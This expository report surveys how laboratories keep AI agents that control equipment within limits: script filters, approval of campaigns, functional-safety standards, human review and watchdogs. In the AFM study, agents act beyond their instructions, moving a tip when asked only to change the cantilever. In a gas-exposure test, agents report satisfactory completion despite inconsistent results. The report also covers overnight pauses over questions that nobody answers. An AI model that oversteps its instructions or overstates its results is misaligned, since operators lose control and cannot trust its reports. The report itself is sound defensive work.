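2. The filter forwards a call only if the call has an authorisation token. An automatically issued token works once, for one tool call with exactly the contents that the filter reviewed. If the agent corrects a single character after approval, it needs a new token. Otherwise the approved script and the script that runs could drift apart without anyone intending it.

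3. A code screen reads the script without running it and looks for operations that an experiment has no reason to contain, such as commands to the host computer's operating system. If it finds one, the filter rejects the script.

4. A separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the real devices. This produces a list of every hardware operation the script would perform, including frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses. The filter compares each value with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device, so two similar lasers can have different maximums.

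5. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues the token. If one value is outside, it blocks the call. If it can't reach a verdict, for example because the simulation computer is offline, it also blocks the call and refers it to a person.

6. A person must authorise sensitive operations, mainly those that could do irreversible damage. Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, for example, releases all the ions, and the laboratory then has to load new ones. Instruments that the simulation doesn't cover also need a token from a person. One of these was a waveform generator that drove a magnetic coil. Tokens from a person can permit a set number of repeats, and the operator can revoke them.

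7. The laboratory withholds the most hazardous hardware altogether. The valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber appears in the simulation, but the configuration marks it as forbidden, so any script that operates it fails. The oven that supplies atoms runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it. The oven has the stronger protection, since an error in the filter could conceivably let a command through to the valve but not to the oven.

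No language model takes part in the automatic decision, so the same script under the same limits always gets the same answer. But the automatic route can approve only scripts whose hardware operations are all fixed before any measurement comes in, such as a sweep through a list of frequencies. This works well for calibration but rules out scripts in which the equipment must respond to a reading partway through. The agent can still look at the results of one script before it writes the next.

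The team then attacked its own filter, using Maryland's live control hardware without ions in the trap. It ran 1,932 scripts, each with a predicted outcome, and about 250 further tests of the filter's internal workings. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including values that built up over repeated loops. It also accepted all 631 of the realistic calibration scripts included as a control group. If those scripts are a fair sample, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. However, the filter was designed for that sort of work, and it would presumably block more unusual experiments more often.

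A low rate of false rejections matters for safety as well as convenience, because people look for ways around a filter that keeps blocking legitimate work. The rate alone doesn't show that the filter stops dangerous actions, since a filter that approved everything would also score 631 out of 631. The attacks also exposed gaps in the code screen and in the simulation. Wang and colleagues plan to close them, partly by replacing the screen's list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones. They haven't yet run the system unattended for a long period, so nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use would come near those gaps.

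### What the operator answers for

Some risky scripts passed because the team had deliberately left them to people to check. Wang and colleagues list these cases in a table of responsibilities, which is probably the easiest part of the paper for another laboratory to copy.

| Matter | What the filter does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limit values | Enforces the number in the configuration, even if it is wrong | Choose each limit, and any limit on a combination of devices |
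| List of devices | Applies limits only to devices on the list | List every device and channel that the agent's scripts could affect |
| Stale approvals | Remembers approved scripts after the limits change | Cancel the stored approvals whenever a limit becomes stricter |
| Settings left over from an earlier run | Checks only the operations in the present script | Answer for settings that a person left in place; the agent's earlier scripts had their own review |

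Limits on combined output are easy to forget. Suppose three channels feed one laser beam, each with a limit of 40 milliwatts, and the optics can handle a total of 100. A script can keep every channel within its limit and still deliver 120 milliwatts. The filter will prevent this only if somebody has also set a limit on the total.

The list of devices needs particular care because Wang and colleagues describe it in two ways that don't quite agree. In their account of the design, the filter blocks a script that uses a device without configured limits, but in the table, a channel outside the configuration is out of scope and passes. These may be different cases. A laboratory that installs the filter should check how it treats unlisted devices by submitting a harmless script that uses one.

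The stale approvals occur because the filter, to save time, stores a fingerprint of each approved script and doesn't simulate an identical copy again. If an operator lowers an amplifier's limit on Tuesday, a script approved on Monday can still run at Monday's level until the operator cancels the stored approval. The team considered it too slow to simulate every script again whenever a limit changed during routine tuning. A laboratory that changes its limits less often could take the fingerprint of the script and the limits together, so that any change to the limits cancels old approvals automatically and nobody has to remember to do it at a busy moment.

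### What limits cannot catch

An experiment can fail in many ways even when every value is within its limits. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a script can satisfy every bound and still run a meaningless sequence. They expect such errors to show up when the agent examines its results, although in one experiment the agent repeatedly needed scientific advice from the operators.

In a VERID test, for example, the agent had to dilute four dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. It placed the pipette tips at the very bottom of the wells, and the simulation allowed this. Dense dye collected there, so each transfer carried forward about 68–70% of the dye instead of 50%. Over all 11 steps, that error would have made the last well roughly 35 times too concentrated. Nothing broke, and limits on volume, position or speed would have caught the problem only if someone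 had already known to require a gap below the tip.

Limits can also protect the device without protecting the sample. A heater may be safe up to 110 °C while the enzyme in the tube stops working at 60 °C. The sample therefore needs its own limits. Somebody has to enter new values for every experiment, and for an unfamiliar material the right values may not be known.

Chemical hazards often come from combinations. If one pump adds 50 millilitres of bleach to a vessel and another adds 50 millilitres of acid, both stay within their permitted volumes, but the mixture releases chlorine gas. To prevent this, software has to track what each vessel contains and check every addition against a table of incompatible substances. VERID keeps a record of vessel contents and applies chemical compatibility rules during its simulation. The record will be wrong if someone has mislabelled a bottle, so a fume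 hood is still necessary.

### Two other ways to draw the boundary

The Duke filter reviews a whole script and then permits or refuses it. Two other designs from 2026 work differently, which affects what each can catch.

*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for self-driving laboratories. It addresses what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", in which a command is valid code but dangerous when a machine carries it out. The framework places a safety kernel, a small body of trusted software, between the AI planner and the equipment. The kernel treats an operation like a bank transfer, which either completes or leaves no trace. It records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole path from the present state to the target, tests the simulated path against the limits, carries out the operation while monitoring it, and confirms the final state.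 A failure at any point aborts the operation. Unlike a bank transfer, an aborted operation can't always be fully reversed, since software can release a reserved instrument but can't take a reagent back out of a flask.

Closer to the hardware, the framework adds a control barrier function. This is a formula that restricts how fast a system may approach a limit as well as how far it may go. Take a furnace with a maximum of 200 °C at temperature T. The safety margin is h = 200 − T, and the controller must keep

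rate of heating ≤ γ × (200 − T)

where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the furnace may heat at up to 5 °C per minute when it is at 150 °C, but only 1 °C per minute at 190 °C. An ordinary limit on the set temperature wouldn't prevent the furnace from arriving at 199 °C too fast to stop. The guarantee does assume that the engineer's equations describe the furnace accurately and that the heater and cooler are strong enough to obey.

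If the agent requests a command that this rule forbids, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted one. This allows the work to continue when a refusal would stop it, which is valuable halfway through a reaction. But the experiment then differs slightly from the one the agent requested. Unless the controller reports the change, the agent may analyse the data as though its original command had been carried out.

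In the example that best illustrates the framework, a planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the kernel blocks the step, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* provides no measurements from the run and leaves deployment results to later versions. The example also depends on a good thermal model of the reaction, and new reactions are the least likely to have one. For now, the framework is better read as a well-argued design than as evidence that the design prevents accidents.

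*The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (Leutner, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the other design, in which language models are connected to a Kerr microscope at a physics laboratory in Mainz. The microscope uses light to image magnetism, in this case tiny stable whirls called skyrmions. A trust boundary in the software separates everything the agent can influence from the instruments. On the instrument side, a fixed configuration limits setting values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths. Programs that the agent writes for itself run on the agent's side, so their commands have to cross the boundary too.

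The limits on steps and waiting times suit magnetic samples, whose state depends on the path by which the fields reached their present values. In both systems the agent can look at a result and choose its next step, but the Mainz boundary checks each action before it reaches the instruments, whereas the Duke filter simulates a whole script before any of it runs. The Mainz design therefore doesn't check a whole sequence in advance, and twenty permitted pulses could together cause harm unless the configuration contains a rule about totals.

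In one run, the agent was turning magnetic stripes into round skyrmions when a pulse within the permitted limits destroyed them all. The agent created new ones and carried on. On a sample that could not be restored, the same pulse would have ended the experiment. Leutner and colleagues describe their system as work in progress and report no series of attacks like Duke's, so it is still unclear how well the boundary holds in practice.

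*Safe-SDL* also distributes responsibility more widely than the Duke table does. It holds scientists responsible for the plan, safety engineers for the limits, and equipment suppliers and integrators for the hardware's behaviour. In a small laboratory, one postdoc may fill all these roles, in which case nobody independent has reviewed the limits.

### Functional safety and its standards

Functional safety is the industrial discipline for deciding how reliable a protective layer needs to be. It covers the part of safety that depends on active systems working correctly when a hazard arises, such as a sensor and relay that cut a heater's power. The general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508.

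The standard ranks protective functions in four safety integrity levels. If a function has to act less than once a year on average, level 1 allows it to fail between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter. In Lundteigen's example, a dangerous situation arises once a year and the protective function fails 5 times in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an accident rate of one every 200 years. If a function acts more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Each level also sets requirements for design methods, testing and staff competence, because a calculated probability doesn't account for every kind of failure.

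The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will clarify how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. In a draft that BSI, the British standards body, circulated under the same title, how it applies depends on a classification from a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469.

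That report, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives guidance rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III. The draft of IEC 61508 covers class I, but it covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification isn't finished. The comment period on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

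The report also classifies AI by how it is used. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it to develop the safety system. At level C, it lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour ensure that it has no effect on the safety function. Existing safety methods can handle any class of AI at level D, but the report identifies no sufficient method for class III at the other levels.

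An agent that sends out-of-range commands makes the protective layer act more often, which looks like level C. To argue for level D, a laboratory would need an interlock that still gives enough protection if the agent sends bad commands constantly. A thermal fuse rated for the heater's full power might qualify, but a software filter on the same computer as the agent almost certainly wouldn't.

Most benches need conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls. Both the current report and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project entry for the new specification, include this arrangement, and a laboratory can build it without waiting for the new documents. IEC 61508 treats inherently safe design as the first choice, followed by guards and protective devices, with warnings to users last. For example, if an experiment never needs more than 12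 volts, a supply that can't produce 24 removes the hazard of that higher voltage without any checking.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose an agent sends 500 commands a day and 1 in 1,000 is out of range. That is one bad command every two days. If a protective layer misses 1 bad command in 1,000, the expected time until one gets through is

1 / (500 × 0.001 × 0.001) = 2,000 days

or about five and a half years. For a device that costs $200 to replace, this may be good enough. A department with 20 such benches should expect a bad command to get through somewhere about every 100 days.

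Now add another layer of the same quality. If the two fail independently, both miss the same command only once in a million times, and the wait grows to 2 million days, or about 5,500 years. Real layers are rarely that independent. Suppose that in 5% of the cases where one layer fails, the same cause disables the other. The chance that both miss a bad command is then

0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

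and the wait is only about 107 years. A small overlap has removed 98% of the benefit.

When the layers' failures overlap, improving the second layer hardly helps. If it missed only 1 command in 10,000, the wait would rise from 107 years to 109. Halving the overlap to 2.5% would raise it to about 211 years. So a laboratory that can fund only one improvement should usually make the layers more different from each other. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such common-cause failures to its hardware part.

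If each bad command is dangerous, these figures can be roughly compared with the standard, which allows up to 10 per million hours at safety integrity level 1 and requires fewer than 1 at level 2. The single layer lets through about 20 per million hours, which is too many even for level 1. The pair with a 5% overlap lets through about 1.06, which comfortably meets level 1 and narrowly misses level 2.

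The calculation makes software look more reliable than it is because it assumes that each miss is independent. A deterministic filter that misses a particular command will miss it every time. If an agent repeats the command, or tries 20 variations after a refusal, its attempts aren't a random sample of all possible errors. The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is also hard to justify without data. The safety analysis for the Therac-25 put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

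Two layers of protection usually share a weakness for ordinary reasons. They may read the same limits file, use the same thermometer, run on the same computer, or rely on numbers from the same person, who misread the data sheet. A driver bound and a simulation often read the same limits file. If somebody types 1,100 °C instead of 110 °C into it, both will approve a command for 900 °C. A driver bound at 110 °C and a thermal fuse that melts at 130 °C have much less in common, because the fuse doesn't read the file, needs no computer and was rated by its manufacturer. The fuse can still fail to protect the equipment if someone mounts it too far from the heater, so a technician should check the mounting before the agent's first run.

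## Reviewing and approving work before it runs

Even with bounds and interlocks in place, a person has to judge before the work starts whether the experiment is worth running. Whoever sets up the bench has to decide how much work that person approves at a time.

### Actions, protocols and campaigns

The smallest unit a person can approve is a single action. The agent stops before any tool call that would change something and waits for approval. "Set temperature, 39" is hard to judge, but a person can judge "heat block 2 from 22 to 39 °C, lid closed, sample B2 inside, cannot be undone" in a few seconds. The approval should apply only to that exact command, as with the ion-trap tokens that the University of Maryland describes. Approving single actions suits rare and irreversible steps, but it works badly for sequences, where the harm may come from the steps combined.

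A protocol contains the complete procedure, so its reviewer can see the order of the steps and the totals. But a list of 20 steps is hard to review by itself. It helps to also show the final contents of each vial, every value the agent filled in itself, the changes since the last approved version, and any check that failed or didn't run.

QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (2026) describes a similar approach to the code that controls the company's quantum computers. Before a person opens a proposed change, the agent has to state which commands it ran, what passed, what failed, what it left unchecked, and which lines it wrote. The rules are kept in the same repository as the code and are stricter in directories closer to the hardware. When the team verified the rules themselves, one test failed. It failed in the same way on the main version of the code, so the change hadn't caused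 it. A reviewer who saw only that one test had failed couldn't have known that. QuEra gives no figures for how many bad changes the rules have stopped.

In a campaign, a person approves the objective, methods, samples and budget once, and the agent may then act within those limits without asking again. The individual experiments don't exist yet, so the reviewer is approving a range of possible experiments. She needs to know the most material the agent could use, the longest it could run, what it may repeat, and when the permission expires. She can test the limits by asking whether she would accept the worst campaign they allow.

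### One approval for 28 wells

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign of this kind at the University of Toronto in unusual detail. The agent worked with an LC-MS, an instrument that separates a mixture by liquid chromatography and then identifies its components by mass. The team wanted to know which oxidant produces the most azo dye from p-toluidine in a known reaction. This isn't obvious from how much p-toluidine is consumed, because some oxidants turn it into other products.

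The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, for a total of 28 wells. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand. The agent chose the order of the measurements, submitted them, interpreted the results and decided which wells to repeat.

The agent needed two permissions to run the campaign. It drafted the limits from the researcher's message, and software checked the measurement method against the instrument's requirements. A card then appeared in the project's chat room listing the candidate wells, objective, method, injection volume and maximum number of injections, with buttons to approve or deny the plan. The agent also could not act unless a separate switch, "Agent execution", was on. The researcher could turn this switch off at any time to pause the agent before its next state-changing action, without cancelling the plan.

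After that, the campaign needed no further sign-off. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Someone may have been watching during that time, but nobody had to do anything.

The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most dye. The best wells of the next three oxidants reached only about 7–8% of its signal, too close together to rank. Integrating the same data in the instrument maker's software gave the same top result, and the team confirmed the dye's identity using a sample they had made separately. Each condition had only one well, so the ranking applies to this plate and may change in a repeat.

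### Refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| What the software found | Requests | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution switched off | 1 | Ask a person to enable it |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | Use the existing campaign |
| Another session using the instrument | 2 | Wait, then resubmit |
| Same call repeated | 3 | Stop and read the last reply |
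| Well already in the queue | 3 | Wait for the result |
| Queue full, at 20 runs | 1 | Wait for a free place |

Most of these refusals were for traffic problems. No request used an unapproved method or broke the injection budget, so the campaign gives little evidence about how the checks would handle an agent that pushed against its limits. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The checks also ran during the long quiet stretch, when there was nothing to refuse.

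The refusals are worth copying because each one included an error message with the reason the request couldn't proceed. The agent had standing instructions to use that information to correct what it did next. It posted its request in the chat room for the researcher when the switch was off, and resubmitted the wells one by one when another session had the instrument.

The table's last column shows why a bare "error" isn't enough. A refusal can mean "never", "later" or "ask a person", and an agent that can't tell which will probably try again. A useful refusal includes the rule, the value requested, the value allowed, whether a retry could succeed, and who can change the rule. An example is "Refused. Well C4 is outside the approved list. Retrying will not help. The campaign's owner can amend the list."

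A person's refusal should come with a reason too. In the Toronto system, denying a campaign leaves it as a draft, which the agent can revise and submit again. Without a reason, the agent has to guess what to change, and the reviewer may face a series of near-identical requests until they approve one in a hurry. Showing the earlier denials beside each new request would make a hasty approval less likely.

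### What the Toronto approval missed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change didn't affect the total, but it showed that the approval protected the limit only against changes made through the interface. People will want to change plans they have already approved, and a system that makes them work around the approval to do so has probably put it in the wrong place. An amendment should bring up the same card again, with the old and new values side by side.

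The budget also covered fewer injections than it appears to, only 20 of the 32. The agent submitted 11 single injections before anyone approved the campaign, and a solvent blank during method development also fell outside the campaign, so none of these 12 counted towards the limit. By design, the execution switch alone permits single injections. A researcher who assumes that only the card gives permission to run injections would be wrong.

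Nobody pressed the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign, so both went untested. The system's checks decide which requests reach the instrument, but none of them screens the proposed experiment for chemical hazards. Here, that job fell to the chemists who reviewed the design and pipetted the oxidants. An agent that prepared its own reactions would need a hazard review before anyone saw the approval card. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting a chemical-safety agent for this, but a second language model shouldn't be the only reviewer of a mixture that could injure somebody.

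The injection budget on the card can also change how an agent works. The team later replayed the plate's data through a simulated instrument in 23 campaigns, with Claude Opus 5 choosing the wells under different budgets. With one or two injections it never found the best well. With four it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when the budget allowed all 28, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at injection 21, although it had been prompted to minimise injections. That was a single run, so it may not be typical. Still, a generous margin may lead the agent to be thorough when the person setting the budget wanted it to be quick, so that person should state in the objective which they want.

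### What more frequent approval would cost

Suppose the Toronto researcher had approved every tool call, at 30 seconds each:

465 × 30 s = 13,950 s ≈ 3 hours 52 minutes

That is half a working day for one plate, and the researcher would spend much of it approving harmless reads, such as loading a file or checking whether the instrument is free. Approving only the agent's 31 injections would take about 15 minutes.

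Fifteen minutes understates the burden, because the requests don't arrive together. During the quiet stretch, the agent submitted a well every 39 minutes on average. A person who took ten minutes to answer each of those 13 requests would have added over two hours to the run and could hardly have done other work that needed concentration. Every request was to inject a well already on the approved list, so it is hard to think of a reason to refuse one.

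Campaign approval looks right for this job because the measurements are routine and each uses a fraction of a microlitre. If each measurement used up a rare sample, the 15 minutes would be worthwhile.

### AutoLabs and the limits of checking a protocol

Protocols are harder to review than single actions because they are long and mostly correct. *AutoLabs*, from PNNL, measured how much an agent's self-checks improve a protocol and also examined what people add.

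The five test experiments ranged from eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to a timed synthesis across several plates. An expert wrote the reference procedures, which were 6 to 21 steps long. The 20 configurations differed in whether they used one agent or several, whether the agents had calculation tools, how the agents checked their own work, and whether they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, its reasoning model o3-mini, or both.

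Two scores matter here. F1 measures whether the procedure has the right steps: it falls when steps are missing and when there are unnecessary ones, and 1 is perfect. The other score measures errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

nRMSE = √(average of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

Here 0 is perfect.

The guided self-check works through its checklist in seven passes, one for each kind of problem, which improved F1. In the unguided check, a model receives the whole conversation and looks for any mistake, stopping when it finds nothing more to change or after five rounds. The unguided check cut the error in chemical amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning, and by more than half for the other set-ups. It also made redundant additions of water, which lowered F1, but these are more a nuisance than a chemical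 error because the vial may still end up with the right amount.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the guided check. The unguided one always used o3-mini, so some of its advantage in checking amounts probably comes from the stronger model. Reasoning mattered a great deal throughout. For example, models without it mistook a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate for the pure liquid, which can leave a vial with a hundredth of the intended dose. Both models are now old, and current agents would presumably make fewer such errors.

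Omissions may be more persistent. The agents nearly always included the step of cooling the plate to 25 °C when the request stated it, but omitted it about half the time when the request did not. A self-check can't easily restore a step that nobody mentioned, unless the checklist includes it.

The design kept human review before execution for a related reason. The agents receive the robot's constraints as ordinary sentences in a prompt, which the paper acknowledges doesn't guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations and unusual cases. Fixed code then translates the finished steps into the robot's file format. In the final version, files for the first four experiments always loaded correctly, but loading doesn't test whether the steps are right, since a file that omits stirring also loads.

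The team also tested AutoLabs with people in the conversation. A systems engineer who knew the robot well worked through all five experiments and substantially improved most of the results, mainly by correcting calculations and conceptual mistakes. But the engineer overlooked a missing stir rate in one experiment, and caps and stir rates assigned to the wrong plates in another. The engineer also missed a stir rate of zero and an unnecessary delay in the timed synthesis. The paper suggests that such details are easy to miss when someone is concentrating on the chemicals.

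Three data scientists and software engineers did worse. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their protocols were less precise than those the system produced after a standard reply of "use your best judgment". They were told to answer the agent's questions without volunteering corrections, so the result doesn't show whether non-experts can spot errors. It does suggest that a vague answer from someone who doesn't know can be worse than no answer. Reviewers should be able to say they don't know and refer the question to the chemist.

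In one case the agent made the engineer's job easier by flagging in its output table that it had left density out of a calculation. The engineer had it recalculate the volumes, but thought a non-expert might have missed the flag. A warning like that should appear at the top of the approval screen and explain what could go wrong.

### How well people review

The engineer's oversights are consistent with a long line of research. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Watching for rare events is tiring, and reviewing a good agent's work is tiring for the same reason, because the agent rarely makes errors.

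Reviewers also have a machine's answer in front of them, which can do more harm than tiredness. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept such an answer over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using simulated flight tasks. All the students had accurate gauges on screen throughout, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

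A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent them. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues is consistent with that conclusion. Forty-four doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received correct advice.

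A more ordinary reason people approve requests by reflex is that most requests deserve approval. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety warnings in their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were justified, which is how overriding becomes a habit. Each unnecessary approval request at a bench likewise makes people a little more used to approving without checking.

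People can also lose skill once a machine does the routine work, which makes their reviews worse. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found an example at four Polish endoscopy centres, where they compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI assistance. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

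None of these people were approving an agent's work at a bench, and *AutoLabs*, which is much closer to that situation, had only one expert. The size of the effect in a laboratory is therefore a guess. It seems fairly safe to assume the direction is the same, and this is a reason not to count an approval as a reliable layer of checking just because a human gave it.

A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in draft protocols, such as a missing stirring step or a swapped plate, and using software to remove them before anything runs. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even this rough estimate is better than assuming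 that reviewers catch everything. The test also shows which errors people miss. If nobody ever notices a missing stir rate, a few lines of fixed software should check for it.

### When nobody answers

QuEra's idle nights show the opposite failure, in which the agent asks a question and no one is there to answer. Both noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* say their information about the overnight waits comes from QuEra, and noze quotes the team as preferring too much caution to too little. Neither says how many nights the team lost or which actions prompted the questions. QuEra's own post about the pilot, *Holding the Light* (2026), doesn't mention the waits, so the account here relies on those two secondhand reports.

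The post says that people reviewed every step, but they can't have approved each trial in advance. Tuning the laser took roughly 12,500 evaluations, which at 30 seconds each would have occupied a person for 104 hours. Software handled the individual trials by detecting and reversing any setting that made the laser lose its lock. The valuable part of the human review was checking the agent's direction. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from spending effort on ideas that looked right but were wrong.

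Pauses that depend on the agent's own judgement of risk are hard to plan for, because nobody knows in the evening what the agent will consider risky overnight. If a question arrives at a random time in a ten-hour night and all work stops until morning, five hours are lost on average. It is better to list the actions that need a person, state that the rest are already approved within the limits, and decide what happens when a question goes unanswered than to tell the agent to be less cautious, which would be a crude fix.

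When a reviewer doesn't respond, what the agent should do depends on the action. It might proceed after 15 minutes if the action is inexpensive and reversible. If the action is irreversible, the agent should treat silence as a refusal and move on to other approved work, such as the remaining plates in the overnight chemical screen. Some work, such as a half-finished reaction, continues while the agent waits, so the plan needs a holding step that a person has approved beforehand, such as cooling the sample.

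Many of these questions could also come up earlier. Liu and colleagues built a simulated instrument for their replays that uses the same agent and submission checks as the real one. A laboratory with a similar simulator could rehearse the night's campaign that afternoon, while someone is still there to answer them.

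## Supervising a run: alarms, stopping and recovery

A rehearsal settles only the questions people think of beforehand, and others come up while the equipment is running. For example, a reaction might run from seven in the evening until seven in the morning. A pump slowly adds a reagent to a litre of mixture in a flask at 60 °C, while a chiller removes heat and a stirrer mixes the contents. Every half hour a robot takes a sample for analysis, and an agent uses the result to adjust the pump within approved limits. If this goes wrong at 3 a.m., someone or something has to notice, bring the flask to a state in which it can safely be left, and decide whether work may start again.

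### What to watch

The equipment is the easiest part to watch. Every second, fixed software can compare the measured temperature, stirrer speed and pump flow, rather than the settings the agent sent, with their expected ranges. It should also repeat the pre-start checks during the run, because a plate can go missing halfway through. The faults that Carnegie Mellon's system blocked were all present before anything moved. The sample needs separate measurements, such as weight or liquid level. Somebody also has to check whether the agent's commands belong to the approved campaign, whether it is repeating itself, and whether the experiment is making progress.

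Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about agents' commands in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*. They built AILA, an agent that runs an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible strip called a cantilever. On AFMBench, their benchmark of 100 tasks on the real instrument, GPT-4o completed about 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 33%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B failed more than half the time.

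In some failures, the agent did more than it was told. When GPT-4o was asked only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip, which could be risky. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". They report that GPT-4o failed to follow instructions 15% of the time, but the figure is uncertain because their error categories for the model add up to 38%, while their stated total is 29%. To address the problem, they hid the documentation for delicate operations, such as laser alignment, and instructed the agent to use only documented functions. Blocking the functions would be a stronger safeguard, since a model may guess a command it hasn't read about.

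Those four models are now old, and later ones are better at turning a direct instruction into the right command. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests on atomic layer deposition, which grows thin films by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. In one test, nine models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 wrote commands for a reactor, and the evaluators compared these with the correct ones. When the request named the gases, six models scored a perfect 1.0 and the average was 0.96. When it named only the desired film, the average over 30 challenges fell to 0.82. Models did worse on counterintuitive chemistry and on processes with little published literature, and research laboratories are likely to work on both. These tests don't measure whether an agent adds unrequested actions during a long run, so they don't show whether sleepwalking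 has gone away.

In another test in the review, agents had to find the shortest gas exposures that still gave full growth in a simulated reactor with realistic noise. The test covered five processes, with ten independent runs per condition. The agents almost always reported that they had finished satisfactorily, and growth was close to its maximum. But the exposure times they chose varied considerably, even from the same starting point, so at least some were longer than necessary. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore a weak reason to end a campaign. A person could first require two searches from different starting points to give exposure times within, say, 10% of each other. Yanguas-Gil also wants evaluations to cover safe failure, including whether an agent can be interrupted and whether it asks for clarification.

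Monitoring more things produces more alarms. Under ISA-18.2, the process industry's alarm standard, only conditions that need a timely response from a person count as alarms, and this is a good rule for a bench too. If 12 sensors each give one false alarm in 30 nights, somebody's phone will ring on about one night in three, and that person will learn to ignore it. Automatic responses can be more sensitive than phone calls. One thermometer reading high is enough to stop the pump, because a needless pause does little harm, but the system might wait until a second thermometer also reads high before it wakes anyone.

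### Heartbeats, watchdogs and lost connections

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs. A watchdog timer is a countdown, ideally in separate hardware, that each heartbeat resets. If the heartbeats stop, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog puts the equipment in its safe state. This works even when a computer has crashed and can't report the fault.

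The length of the countdown depends on how fast trouble develops. Suppose a heater at 95 °C has a limit of 110 °C. If it sticks on, it climbs by 5 °C a minute, and after switching off it coasts up another 5 °C. The time available is

(110 − 95 − 5) / 5 = 2 minutes

so a one-minute countdown leaves a reasonable margin. An agent may well think for longer than that. The heartbeat that protects the heater should therefore come from the control program that reads the thermometer, and the agent can have a separate countdown of perhaps 15 minutes.

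*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work. Its agent uses a program written for each campaign to run the repeated experiments as a background task. A monitor passes progress and heartbeat events to the agent, waking it if it is idle, and copies them to the user's screen. Partway through a campaign measuring the angle at which droplets meet a surface, the agent found and corrected a measurement failure. If the agent has crashed and nobody is looking at the screen, only a watchdog on the equipment side will help.

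A program can keep sending a heartbeat after it has stopped doing its job. On embedded boards, a classic mistake is to reset the watchdog from a timer interrupt, which can keep running after the main program has frozen. It is better to reset it only after a fresh sensor reading has passed a check. The firmware should also count watchdog resets, because a board that restarts every ten minutes can look healthy to an agent that reads only the latest log.

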